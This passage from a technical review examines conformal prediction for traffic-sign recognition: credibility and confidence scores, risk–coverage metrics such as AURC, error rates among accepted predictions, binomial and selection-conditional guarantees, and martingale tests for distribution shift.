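Both numbers describe how the prediction set shrinks as ε increases. The set is down to one label once ε reaches the second-highest p-value, and it is empty once ε reaches the highest. For the handwritten 6 in the first section, the two highest p-values were 1.43% for "4" and 1.07% for "2". The predicted label is therefore "4", which is wrong. Its confidence is 98.9% and its credibility is 1.4%. Confidence is high because there is strong evidence against all the other digits, but the evidence against "4" is nearly as strong.

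The table gives p-values for four windows. Its last two columns add up credibility and confidence with different weights a and b.

| Window | Limit 30 | Limit 80 | Stop | Credibility | Confidence | a = 1, b = 1 | a = 0.5, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One label fits | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 1.38 |
| Two labels fit | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 1.10 | 0.70 |
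| No label fits | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| One label fits moderately | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.94 | 1.09 | 1.015 |

The car should accept "30" when only that label fits well. When two labels fit, it might wait for a closer view, and when none fits, it may be looking at a type of sign that the network never learned. Credibility (the highest p-value) and confidence (1 minus the second-highest p-value) always add up to at least 1, so they cannot both be close to zero.

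A valid p-value for the true label is spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, so about half of all correct predictions have a credibility below 0.5. The last row, which uses the track-level p-values from the example with 99 held-out tracks, shows one such prediction. Boursinos and Koutsoukos describe the ideal case as one p-value close to one and the rest close to zero, but a rule that required high credibility would reject many predictions for which the evidence against every other label is strong.

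### The score and the threshold

The assurance evaluator, as Boursinos and Koutsoukos call the part of the system that accepts or rejects a label, combines the two numbers into one score:

k = a × credibility + b × confidence.

The method accepts the label if k exceeds a threshold θ. With equal weights, k is one plus the gap between the two highest p-values. The window with two fitting labels then gets a k of 1.10, slightly above the 1.09 of the moderate but correct window. Halving the weight of credibility puts the correct window above both the window with two fitting labels and the window in which no label fits. Using confidence alone would rank the window in which no label fits above all the others.

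Boursinos and Koutsoukos choose the weights a and b by grid search, trying many pairs of values between −1 and 1 and keeping the best. Doubling both weights does not change the order of the predictions, so the search tunes only one quantity, the balance between credibility and confidence. They do not say which data they used for the search. If they used the test tracks, the reported results are somewhat too good, though the single-frame baseline may have had the same advantage.

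The grid includes a = 0 and b = 0, so the best combination cannot do worse than credibility or confidence alone on the tuning data, but it can on new data. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) fitted weights for several trust scores on 1,000 images and tested them on 10,000 others. The highest class probability alone ranked a random wrong prediction as less trustworthy than a random correct one 92.3% of the time. Adding two more signals, including the distance to the average image of the predicted class, reduced this to 88.1%. The experiment covered one network and one dataset, and the fitting method did not optimize the ranking directly. Still, the result is a reason to report how well credibility and confidence do separately, which the traffic-sign study does not.

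### A curve for ten predictions

Raising the threshold θ lowers the acceptance rate and usually also lowers the risk, which is the error rate among accepted predictions. Plotting risk against acceptance rate for every threshold gives the risk–acceptance curve, which most papers call the risk–coverage curve.

Suppose a system, A, has made ten predictions. Sorted from the highest score to the lowest, the fourth and ninth are wrong.

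| Predictions accepted | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong predictions among them | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Risk | 0% | 0% | 0% | 25% | 20% | 16.7% | 14.3% | 12.5% | 22.2% | 20% |

The area under the curve (AURC) is the average of the ten risks, 0.131, and lower is better. It would be 0.031 if the two errors had the lowest scores and 0.486 if they had the highest. Uninformative scores would give 0.2 on average, which is the error rate of all ten predictions.

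Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, write the AURC as a weighted count of errors. With n predictions, an error in position i from the top contributes

(1/i + 1/(i + 1) + … + 1/n) / n,

because it raises the risk at every acceptance rate from i/n upwards. With ten predictions, an error in first place contributes 0.293 and one in last place 0.01.

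The 2022 paper misprints the loss function in its definition of risk, assigning 1 to a correct label and 0 to a wrong one instead of the reverse. As printed, the formula computes the accuracy among accepted predictions, and minimizing its average would select the worst possible score. The reported AURCs must use the correct loss, because the printed one would turn the single-frame value of 0.011 into 0.989.

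The result can also depend on whether scores equal to the threshold are accepted and how a risk of 0/0 is reported. The paper places a threshold at each observed score but accepts only scores strictly above it, so the highest threshold accepts nothing and the risk is 0/0. Gogulapati reports such a risk as undefined. Reporting it as zero would make a system that never answers look perfect. Accepting scores equal to θ as well avoids the 0/0 case.

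Tied scores cause a larger distortion. If system A gives its top four predictions the same score, no threshold can separate them, but a program that sorts them anyway may put the wrong one anywhere from first to fourth, so the AURC can range from 0.131 to 0.314. Gogulapati averages over all orders of the tied predictions, which gives 0.206. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) found that one existing implementation ordered ties arbitrarily and that another let the risk drop to zero below the lowest acceptance rate the scores could produce. The second approach favoured methods that give many predictions the same top score. Conformal p-values are prone to ties because they are counts divided by a fixed number. For example, the confidence is exactly 1 for every window in which all the wrong labels have a combined p-value of zero. Boursinos and Koutsoukos do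 not say how they handled ties.

### The reported gain and the delay it requires

For single frames, the AURC on the traffic-sign sequences was 0.011, an average risk of 1.1% across acceptance rates. All four ECDF rules had a lower AURC at every window length.

| Frames in the window | Sum or product | Minimum | Maximum | Full windows in a 30-frame track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no combining) | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 30 |
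| 2 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 29 |
| 3 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.006 | 28 |
| 4 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 27 |
| 6 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 25 |
| 9 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 22 |

The rules never differ by more than 0.001, which is the precision of the published figures. Most of the improvement comes from the first few frames. The AURC falls by about 0.007 between one frame and four, but by only about 0.001 between four and nine.

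Longer windows delay the first answer. If a car approaches at a constant speed, the benchmark's 30 frames are evenly spaced along the road, so a four-frame window is full after 10% of the recorded approach and a nine-frame window after 28%. This delay comes at the start, when the sign is farthest away, so it may be harmless on a clear road. It matters more if a lorry hides the sign until only ten frames remain.

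The window lengths do not apply directly to raw video, because Stallkamp and colleagues kept only some of the frames in long tracks. A developer would need to space the frames by the distance travelled or the size of the sign to get a similar variety of views.

The AURC leaves out the frames spent waiting for a window to fill if it is computed only over full windows. Suppose a nine-frame system accepts 80% of its full windows. It then answers on an average of 17.6 of the 30 frames in each track, or 59%. Even if it accepted every full window, it would answer on only 22 frames, or 73%. It should therefore be compared with a single-frame system that accepts 59% of its frames, not 80%.

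The majority vote of Groß and colleagues can start without waiting, because its window grows from the first frame. The newest frame decides ties, and two frames that disagree are always tied, so the vote cannot improve on the newest frame's prediction until the third frame. P-values carry more information than votes and could help from the second frame on. With a growing window, the ECDF method would need a separate ECDF for each window length, since a sum of nine p-values is not comparable with a sum of three.

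### Old frames after the sign changes

If the tracker again misses a change from "speed limit 80" to "speed limit 30", the window also delays the response to the new sign. Suppose each frame gives the sign in view a p-value of 0.5 and the other label 0.01. A single-frame system switches immediately. With nine frames and the sum rule, the totals for "80" and "30" are 4.5 and 0.09 before the change, and 4.01 and 0.58 at the first new frame. The system still strongly favours "80", and "30" takes the lead only at the fifth new frame.

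By contrast, the minimum and maximum each give both labels the same p-value as long as the window contains frames of both signs (0.01 for the minimum and 0.5 for the maximum). Because the two highest p-values are equal, k has its lowest possible value with equal weights, and the car can decline. It has to keep declining for eight frames, but it does not confidently report the old limit. The nearly identical AURCs of the four rules do not reflect this difference because every test track shows only one sign.

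Groß and colleagues clear the stored frames whenever the tracker detects that the object's location has changed. This removes outdated evidence if the tracker is right. If the tracker reports changes that did not happen, the car keeps losing useful frames and may never fill a fixed window.

### What else could explain the gain

As with the calibration errors, the longer windows may have been tested on easier frames, because a nine-frame system scored only on full windows skips the first eight frames. Groß and colleagues also found that the single-frame error rate fell as the sign grew larger in the image.

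An invented example shows how much leaving out the early frames could matter. Suppose the single-frame error rate is 20% in the first eight frames and 3% in the other 22. The average is then 7.5%, close to the 7.7% that Boursinos and Koutsoukos report for nearest-neighbour labels on the sequences. Leaving out the first eight frames, without combining any p-values, divides the AURC by 2.5 if the scores carry no information and by 6.4 if they rank every error last. The reported improvement from 0.011 to 0.003 is a factor of about 3.7, which is within this range.

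Omitting early frames is a less convincing explanation for the two-frame windows, which leave out only the first frame of each track but already lower the AURC to 0.007. Even if the scores ranked every error last, the classifier would have to mislabel about half of all first frames for their omission to produce a drop of this size. Fewer errors would be enough only if they had unusually high scores. So combining two frames probably helped, but it is unclear how much of the further gain comes from combining frames.

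A fair test would score every window length on frames 9 to 30. Another comparison could use all 30 frames and count the missing early answers as rejections, which would show the effect of the delay.

Recalibration is a less plausible alternative explanation here than it was for the calibration errors. An ECDF shared by all classes never reverses the order of two p-values, so applying it to single frames would leave the predicted label unchanged, apart from ties. It could change the order of predictions only by changing the balance between credibility and confidence.

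The AURC also depends on both how often the chosen labels are wrong and how well the scores identify the errors, as *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) points out for a chemistry application. Boursinos and Koutsoukos do not report the share of wrong labels for each window length, so the improvement may be because combined p-values choose better labels, because their scores identify wrong labels better, or both.

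With about 131 test tracks, a few signs can determine the result. A track that is misclassified in every window and ranked a third of the way down adds about 0.008 to the AURC, as much as the difference between using one frame and nine. Moving such a track from four-fifths to nine-tenths of the way down the ranking lowers the AURC by 0.0009, which is about the largest difference between the ECDF rules. The steady decline over eight window lengths is weaker evidence than eight independent results would be, because all eight used the same tracks.

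### A lower AURC at the wrong threshold

The AURC averages over all thresholds, but an operator runs the system at only one. Compare system A with a system B that also makes two errors in ten predictions, with the errors ranked first and last. B's AURC is 0.303, more than twice A's 0.131, but an operator who accepts nine predictions gets one error with B and two with A. Three-fifths of B's AURC comes from acceptance rates of 30% or less, which this operator does not use.

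*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) argues that the AURC gives too much weight to errors with high scores. On a standard set of small photographs, one system was more accurate than another and ranked its errors better, but had a worse AURC because four of its 446 errors had very high scores. Those four photographs were ambiguous or wrongly labelled.

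Their alternative, the AUGRC, averages the share of all predictions that are both accepted and wrong. Because it divides by all predictions, an error's contribution falls evenly with its rank. With ten predictions, an error in first place counts ten times as much as one in last place, compared with 29 times when dividing by only the accepted predictions. Switching to the AUGRC changed which of the 13 scores ranked in the top three on five of six datasets.

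The AUGRC is 0.09 for A and 0.11 for B, so A still ranks ahead of B. The AUGRC is also an average over thresholds. Traub and colleagues designed it for comparing methods in general, which they distinguish from evaluating one application at a fixed threshold. If some acceptance rates are irrelevant, they suggest averaging over only part of the curve.

*One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) reports a similar conflict on real data between a predictor's raw top score and its margin over the runner-up, which resemble credibility and the gap between the two highest p-values. In one text-matching task, the margin did better over the curve as a whole, but the raw score did better by 8.2 percentage points at the operating point under study. Neither difference was statistically clear. The paper also notes that when two scores rank the same predictions, the AUGRC always orders the scores the same way as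 the AUROC (the probability that a correct prediction outranks a wrong one), so it is not an independent check.

An operator can compare the systems more directly by the highest acceptance rate each allows at a tolerable risk. At a risk limit of 15%, A can accept eight of its ten predictions and B nine. At 5%, A can accept three and B none, so which system is better depends on the limit. Choosing the threshold from a test curve does not by itself guarantee that the risk will stay below the limit on new signs.

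All these measures weight every error equally, but reading "speed limit 30" as "speed limit 80" is more dangerous than the reverse. *UtilityBench* (2026), a proposal for evaluating language models, proves that two systems can have the same risk at every acceptance rate and still differ in how serious their errors are. The system with the lower AURC can even be worse when errors are weighted by their seriousness.

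The risk per window also does not determine the risk per sign. If the system accepts all 2,200 predictions from 100 tracks of 22 windows each, and 22 predictions are wrong, the risk per window is 1%. But if each error is in the first window of a different track, and the car acts on the first label it accepts, it misreads 22% of the signs.

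## The error rate among accepted predictions

Suppose a car accepts a label only when it is the only one in the prediction set. With ICP at ε = 0.05, more than 5% of the accepted labels can be wrong, because the 5% limit applies to all inputs together and the acceptance rule tends to select the inputs on which ICP can make an error.

Suppose a classifier with two classes, "speed limit 30" and "speed limit 80", is run on 1,000 inputs. At ε = 0.05, ICP misses the true label on about 50 of them. If 600 of the prediction sets contain both labels, none of those can be wrong. The other 400 sets contain one label each and account for all of the roughly 50 errors, so about 12.5% of the accepted labels are wrong. Merging p-values over a window or calibrating them on whole tracks does not remove this selection effect, because the guarantee still limits the error rate over all inputs, not over the accepted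 ones alone.

Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, derive the general formula for two classes. An empty set is always an error and a set with both labels never is. If ICP's error rate is exactly ε, the error rate among single-label sets is therefore

(ε − share of empty sets) / (share of single-label sets).

If 20 of the 400 smaller sets were empty, the other 380 would contain 30 errors, a rate of 7.9%. With more than two classes, sets of several labels can also miss the true label, so the formula gives only an upper limit.

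The effect can be large on real data. Johansson, Sönströd and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence Classifiers with Guaranteed Accuracy or Precision*, ran ICP at ε = 0.05 on a two-class credit dataset. The prediction sets missed the true label 5.1% of the time and contained 1.728 labels on average. If no set was empty, 27.2% of them had a single label, and about 19% of those single labels were wrong. Jin and Ren (2024), in *Confidence on the Focal*, cite a worse case from drug discovery. At ε = 0.01, more than 30% of the sets that contained only the label "active" were wrong.

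### Estimating the rate without new labels

A developer can estimate the error rate among accepted predictions from the p-values alone. Johansson and colleagues do this with a method they adapted from 2018 work by Linusson and co-workers. They sort a batch of n new inputs by confidence, which is one minus the second-highest p-value. If m of the inputs have a confidence of at least λ, the expected number of errors among them is n(1 − λ), and the estimated error rate is

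n(1 − λ) / m.

With n = 1,000, λ = 0.95 and m = 400, this again gives 12.5%. A user who can tolerate an average of k wrong labels per batch can accept every prediction with confidence of at least 1 − k/n.

The estimate is also an upper limit when there are more than two classes. If an accepted label is wrong, the true label's p-value is at most the second-highest one, and therefore at most 1 − λ. A valid p-value is that low with probability at most 1 − λ. So on average, at most a share 1 − λ of all inputs can be both accepted and wrong. This limit also applies to the score k of Boursinos and Koutsoukos. With equal weights, k can exceed 1.95 only if the confidence exceeds 0.95, so a threshold of θ = 1.95 keeps the share of accepted errors among all inputs at or below 5%. If the car accepts only a fifth of its inputs, up to a quarter of the accepted labels can still be wrong.

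Johansson and colleagues tested the method on ten two-class datasets with rejection rates from 10% to 90%. They report that its error-rate estimates were almost perfect on average over 100 random splits, while the classifiers' own probabilities were overconfident on the datasets they discuss in detail. They also estimated the error rate separately for a single predicted label by calibrating only on examples to which the model assigns that label. *Multi-class Classification with Reject Option and Performance Guarantees using Conformal Prediction* (García-Galindo, López-De-Castro and Armañanzas, 2024) extends the approach to more than two classes.

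The estimate assumes that ICP's error rate is ε, which is true on average over calibration sets, but the rate for a particular set can be higher or lower. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues criticize earlier papers for ignoring this difference. With 999 independent calibration examples and ε = 0.05, about one deployed system in twenty has an overall error rate above 6.2%. If such a system accepts 40% of its inputs, as in the two-class example, more than 15% of its accepted labels are wrong.

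The method also needs a batch of inputs, so it cannot determine whether a car's classification of the sign ahead is reliable. A manufacturer could still apply it to unlabelled recordings from a fleet, although correlation between frames makes the actual number of errors less predictable.

### Choosing the threshold with a binomial bound

With labelled data, a team can count the errors among accepted predictions and choose a threshold that keeps them rare. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) do this in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* for any score that ranks predictions by trustworthiness, so the method also works with the score k.

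Start with one threshold, fixed in advance. Apply it to labelled examples that played no part in training, and suppose it accepts m predictions, of which j are wrong. The observed risk is j/m, but the true risk could be higher. The upper bound b is the risk at which j or fewer errors in m predictions would have a probability of exactly δ:

sum over i from 0 to j of C(m, i) × bⁱ(1 − b)^(m−i) = δ.

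Here C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i predictions out of m. If the examples are independent, the true risk exceeds b with probability at most δ. With no errors, the equation reduces to (1 − b)^m = δ, so 300 correct predictions give b = 1.0% at δ = 0.05. With two errors among the 300, the observed risk is 0.7%, but b is 2.1%.

The next table shows how many accepted predictions a team needs at δ = 0.05.

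| Errors among accepted predictions | To show a risk of at most 5% | To show a risk of at most 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

The team usually wants to try several thresholds and keep the most lenient one that meets its error limit. Geifman and El-Yaniv use a binary search, which takes about log₂N steps for N labelled examples. They divide δ by the number of steps to allow for the repeated tests.

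On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, their network mislabelled about 6.5% of the images. They chose a threshold on about 5,000 labelled photographs, with a risk limit of 1% and δ = 0.001. The system accepted 78.6% of a further 5,000 photographs and mislabelled 0.92% of those it accepted. The error rate among accepted test photographs also stayed below the bound for the five other limits they tried, from 2% to 6%.

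Their proof sketch has a gap. It treats the thresholds as fixed, but the search uses the labels at each step to pick the next one. Dividing δ by the number of steps does not fully account for this, since the second step alone could use either of two thresholds.

The team can avoid this problem by listing its thresholds from strictest to most lenient before looking at the labels, then testing them in that order, each at the full δ. It stops at the first threshold whose bound exceeds the limit and uses the one before it. The team can end up with a threshold that is too risky only if the first such threshold on the list passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ. The strictest threshold must still accept enough examples to have a chance of passing, which means at least 299 at a risk limit of 1% and δ = 0.05.

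### Recalibrating on inputs that would also be accepted

Another fix, from Jin and Ren, is to compare an accepted input only with calibration examples that the car would also have accepted in that input's place. They call these the reference set. The ordinary calibration set is no longer a fair comparison once the car has accepted an input, because it includes many examples that the car would have declined.

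To find the reference set for a candidate label y, give the new input the label y and swap it with calibration example i. Then run the acceptance rule again. If the rule accepts example i in the new input's place, i belongs to the reference set R(y). After repeating this for every calibration example, compute

p(y) = (1 + number of examples i in R(y) with Sᵢ ≥ s(x, y)) / (|R(y)| + 1),

where |R(y)| is the size of the reference set. The new prediction set contains every label with a p-value above ε.

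For some rules, the reference set can be found without swapping. If the car accepts every input for which the network's highest class probability is above 0.9, the reference set consists of the calibration examples whose highest class probability is also above 0.9. A rule that accepts single-label prediction sets is more complicated, because those sets depend on the calibration scores, which change slightly with each swap.

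The rank argument then applies within the smaller group. If the new input and the calibration examples are exchangeable, each member of the group is equally likely to have been the accepted input. The new set therefore contains the true label with probability at least 1 − ε, given that the car accepted the input. Jin and Ren call this selection-conditional coverage. The acceptance rule may use the calibration data, but it must not depend on their order.

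Suppose again that there are two classes, and that 29 of 999 calibration examples have scores at least as large as that of "speed limit 80" for a new input. The ordinary p-value is 30/1,000 = 0.03, so ICP at ε = 0.05 excludes "80" and the car accepts "30". Now suppose that 399 of the calibration examples would also have been accepted, including all 29 with the large scores. Using only those 399 examples, the p-value rises to 30/400 = 0.075, and "80" returns to the set.

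The corrected set shows that the evidence against "80" was weaker than it looked, but the set again contains two labels. If the car acts only on corrected sets that still have a single label, it makes a second selection, and the guarantee does not cover the error rate among the selected sets. The binomial threshold therefore works better for a car that has to act on one label, because it bounds the error rate of the labels the car uses.

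The reference set is more useful when a person or another program can work with several labels. A team can also use a narrower selection than acceptance, for example by comparing signs that the car reads as "stop" only with calibration signs that it would also accept as "stop". Each restriction makes the reference set smaller. With 99 held-out tracks and an acceptance rate of 40%, the reference set has about 40 members, so no p-value can be below about 0.024 and no prediction set at ε = 0.01 can exclude a label.

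### The false coverage rate

A system that handles a stream of signs can also aim to limit the share of wrong prediction sets among the sets it reports. The false coverage rate (FCR) is the expected value of this share, which is counted as zero when the system reports no sets.

For a single input, the FCR is the probability that the system reports a set and the set is wrong, which is at most ε for any valid set. In the two-class example, the FCR for a single input is 5%, but the error rate among accepted predictions is 12.5%. Jin and Ren point out that the FCR does not address selection when there is only one new input. Over a long stream of independent inputs, the FCR in the example approaches 12.5%, because almost every stream then has many accepted predictions.

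Conversely, the FCR can be high even when each accepted input has a low probability of error. Suppose each stream contains nine signs. In half the streams, the car accepts all nine and gets them all right. In the other half, perhaps in fog, it accepts only one, at a random position, and gets it wrong. At each position, the probability of an error given acceptance is 10%. But the share of errors among accepted predictions is 0% in half the streams and 100% in the other half, so the FCR is 50%.

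Jin and Ren rule out such cases with a stronger guarantee that also holds conditional on the number of accepted inputs. This guarantee fails in the example because every stream with exactly one acceptance has an error. Jin and Ren prove that the stronger guarantee keeps the FCR at or below ε.

In 2020, Weinstein and Ramdas proposed LORD-CI, a method for inputs that arrive one at a time. Before each input, the system chooses a significance level using only its past decisions. The levels used so far, including those for inputs it declined, may add up to at most ε times the number of sets reported (or to ε if it has reported none). If the system reports 40% of its sets and ε = 0.05, the levels can average only about 0.02. Stricter levels make the prediction sets larger, so a system that reports only single-label sets will report fewer of them, which lowers the allowed average further.

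### Errors in earlier online procedures

Some systems receive the true label soon after each prediction and can add it to their calibration data. In *Online Selective Conformal Prediction*, Sale and Ramdas (2025) found that several ways of doing this do not provide selection-conditional coverage, including one previously claimed to provide it. The problem arises when the acceptance rule depends on earlier decisions, for example when a system becomes more selective after accepting many inputs.

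Calibrating on all past inputs does not account for selection. Calibrating only on the past inputs that the current rule would accept is still not enough, because those inputs helped determine the rule and the new input did not. Swapping a past input with the new one could therefore change the rule.

Bao and co-workers tried to solve this in 2024 by adding a check. They keep a past input A in the calibration set only if the rule in use when A arrived would have given the same decision for the new input, C. Swapping A and C then leaves the sequence of rules unchanged. But suppose another past input, B, also passed the check against C. After the swap, B would have to pass the check against A, a check that was never run. B may fail it and drop out, so the calibration set can depend on which input came last, and the rank argument fails.

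In a simulation by Sale and Ramdas, all three methods had error rates above the 40% target. Their repair, EXPRESS, keeps a past input only if every earlier rule would have treated it the same way as the new one. The kept inputs and the new one are then interchangeable, so both selection-conditional coverage and the FCR guarantee hold. However, few past inputs may meet this strict condition. In the same simulation, about 18% of the prediction intervals were infinitely long, equivalent to a set containing every label. Two variants reduce this problem. One checks only the most recent inputs, and the other combines EXPRESS with a fixed calibration set.

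A car gets no feedback on the signs it has passed, but it can still calibrate on the members of a fixed calibration set that its current rule would accept. Sale and Ramdas show that this is valid if the rule does not depend on the calibration set. A rule that accepts single-label prediction sets breaks this condition unless those prediction sets are computed from separate calibration data. LORD-CI also has a proven guarantee with a fixed calibration set, but Sale and Ramdas do not know whether the guarantee still holds when the system adds new data to that set.

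*Online selective conformal inference* (Humbert, Gazin and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption of exchangeability. Its method, OnlineSCI, adjusts its threshold after each accepted prediction, once the true label is known. The method bounds the observed share of errors among accepted predictions for any sequence of inputs. If the inputs are identically distributed and meet further conditions, the probability of an error on the next accepted input also approaches the target error rate.

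In a two-class simulation with a target error rate of 10%, an adaptive method that updates after every input had an error rate far above the target among its single-label sets, while OnlineSCI stayed close to it. On electricity prices, where the system made predictions only after a low price, OnlineSCI again came much closer to the target than the adaptive method did.

Guarantees of this type can take many accepted inputs to become useful. Sale and Ramdas give a bound for a simpler adaptive method that adds or subtracts a fixed step. If both ε and the step are 0.05 and the method starts at ε, the observed error rate after N reported sets is within 20/N of the target, which is 20 percentage points after 100 sets and 2 points after 1,000.

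### One decision per track

The repairs differ in what they bound and in the data they require.

| Repair | What it bounds | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Binomial threshold | Risk of accepted labels, with probability 1 − δ over the labelled data | Independent examples |
| Reference set | Error rate of the corrected set given acceptance, on average over calibration sets | Exchangeable examples |
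| LORD-CI | False coverage rate | Exchangeable examples and a fixed calibration set |
| EXPRESS | Error rate given acceptance, and false coverage rate | Exchangeable examples, with new labels arriving later |
| OnlineSCI | Observed share of errors among accepted predictions | Any sequence, with new labels arriving later |

Consecutive frames do not meet the first four conditions. Suppose a system accepts all 22 windows in each of 100 tracks and makes no errors. If a team counts these as 2,200 independent successes, the binomial bound on the error rate at δ = 0.05 is 0.14%. If the windows in a track always succeed or fail together, there are only 100 independent outcomes, and the bound should be 3.0%.

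The team can avoid this by having the system make one decision per track. For example, the car could act on the first label whose score exceeds the threshold and decline if none does before the track ends. Each held-out track then yields one result: correct, wrong or declined. As with track-level calibration, the frames in a track can depend on one another in any way. The test must use the car's rule for choosing the decisive window, because a low risk per window does not guarantee a low risk per sign.

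If the tracks are independent, the binomial bound applies to the risk per sign. With about 131 test tracks, the traffic-sign study could not have shown a risk below 2.3% at δ = 0.05, even if the system had accepted every track and made no errors. Showing that the risk is at most 1% takes 299 accepted tracks without an error. At an acceptance rate of 80%, that requires about 374 tracks, slightly fewer than the 392 that Groß and colleagues set aside for testing.

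If tracks from the same drive always succeed or fail together, 300 correct tracks from ten drives count as only ten outcomes, and the bound is 26% instead of 1%. Using one random track per drive avoids this but discards most of the data.

The reference-set method needs a weaker assumption than the binomial bound, because it only requires the tracks to be exchangeable. In the foggy-week example, it is still valid on average over such weeks. The binomial bound is unreliable there because 300 successes in a clear week are weak evidence about the risk in fog.

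Neither method accounts for a change in the signs the car encounters after testing. A commuter's car may pass the same sign every morning and accept the wrong label each time, even if its risk on randomly chosen signs is below 1%.

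## Testing and recalibrating while the stream runs

Every guarantee so far assumes that the signs a car encounters on the road resemble those in its calibration set. Snow, a dirty lens or a redesigned sign can break this assumption at any time. A system that runs for months can check for such changes by testing whether its inputs are still exchangeable. If it also receives the true label soon after each prediction, it can keep adjusting its significance level to keep the error rate near the target.

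### Betting against uniform p-values

According to Vovk (2019), in *Testing randomness*, all known methods for testing exchangeability as data arrive use conformal test martingales. Such a martingale is the capital of an imaginary gambler who bets that the p-values are not uniform. The gambler starts with one unit and, after each p-value p, multiplies the capital by

κp^(κ−1),

where κ is a number between 0 and 1 chosen in advance. The average of this factor over uniform p-values is 1, so the game is fair as long as nothing has changed. With κ = 0.5 the factor is 1/(2√p), and the gambler gains whenever p is below 0.25.

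| Input | p-value | Factor | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.625 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 2.5 | 1.56 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 5 | 7.81 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 5 | 39.1 |

The system raises an alarm when the capital reaches 1/δ, where δ is the tolerated probability of a false alarm. At δ = 0.05 the threshold is 20, so the alarm comes at the fifth input. At δ = 0.01 the threshold is 100, which the capital has not reached by the fifth input, so the betting continues.

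Ville's inequality justifies this threshold. In a fair game that starts with one unit, the probability that the gambler's capital ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. With δ = 1/20, for example, if the gambler could reach 20 units with a probability above 1/20, stopping there would give an average capital above 1, which a fair game doesn't allow. The bound covers the whole stream, however long it runs, so the system can check for an alarm after every input.

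Like Fisher's statistic, the capital depends only on the product of the p-values and their number. It grows most with a small κ when a few p-values are tiny, and with a κ near 1 when many are slightly low. Since the kind of change is unknown, a common choice is to average the capital over all κ from 0 to 1, which gives 22 in the example. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest a gentler factor, (1 − λp)/(1 − λ/2). With λ = 1, the capital can at most double with each input.

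### Why the p-values have to be independent

The game is fair only if each factor averages at most 1 given all the earlier p-values. Uniformity of each p-value by itself does not guarantee this.

Online conformal p-values meet this condition. They compare each new score with all the scores so far instead of a fixed calibration set:

pₜ = (number of scores larger than Sₜ + Uₜ × number of scores equal to Sₜ) / t.

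Both counts run over S₁, …, Sₜ, so Sₜ counts as equal to itself, and Uₜ is a random number between 0 and 1. If the inputs are exchangeable, the third score is equally likely to be the smallest, the middle one or the largest, regardless of which of the first two was larger. Each new rank is therefore independent of the earlier ranks. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) states that, under exchangeability, these p-values are independent and uniform. A team can simulate the gambler's capital with random numbers and set the alarm threshold from the simulated runs, as *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales* (2026) does.

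P-values from one fixed calibration set do not have this property. For example, suppose the calibration set has a single score c, and two new scores, A and B, come from the same distribution as c. Each new score exceeds c with probability 1/2. But if A exceeds c, then c is probably low, and B exceeds it with probability 2/3. A gambler with κ = 0.5 who has just seen a low p-value can expect to gain 14% on the next bet.

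Roughly half of all calibration sets give p-values that are slightly low on average for as long as the system uses them. With a large calibration set, the resulting advantage per bet is tiny, but a gambler who averages over all κ eventually profits from it. With 1,000 calibration examples, a false alarm typically takes tens of thousands of inputs, which a camera at 25 frames per second delivers within an hour.

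Online p-values have a different weakness. After a change, strange inputs join the comparison group, so later strange inputs soon look ordinary. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) calls this test-time contamination, and *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) also notes that the signal erodes. Suppose 1,000 ordinary inputs come first and every later input is stranger than all of them. The 1,000th strange input then has a p-value between 0 and 0.5. After about 2,100 strange inputs, the capital of a gambler with κ = 0.5 tends to shrink again.

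In *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, Kuang and Xia (2026) keep the calibration set fixed and correct the betting odds instead. They derive the exact distribution of the next rank given the earlier ones, which follows the same logic as Pólya's urn. The n calibration scores divide the number line into n + 1 gaps, and if m of the first t new scores have landed in a gap, the next one lands there with probability (m + 1)/(n + t + 1). Bets at these odds are fair, so Ville's inequality applies. Kuang and Xia also prove that the size of the calibration set limits the power of any detector that makes no assumptions about the distribution. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* describes a method by Shaer and co-workers that also keeps the set fixed but penalizes the gambler for the uncertainty in it. Kuang and Xia report that their method detects shifts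 better than this one on both synthetic and real data.

Software and applications don't always include such a correction. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, offer martingales in a public package and plot some that use one fixed calibration set, but they warn that these plots are only illustrative. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) also runs its betting test against a fixed set of 500 scores and calls its false-alarm claims nominal. It reports false alarms in at most 1% of test streams for all four classifiers, but it drew those streams from the same 500 scores, so the experiment excludes the mismatch between reference set and test data that makes a fixed set risky.

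### Unfamiliar weather in a driving simulator

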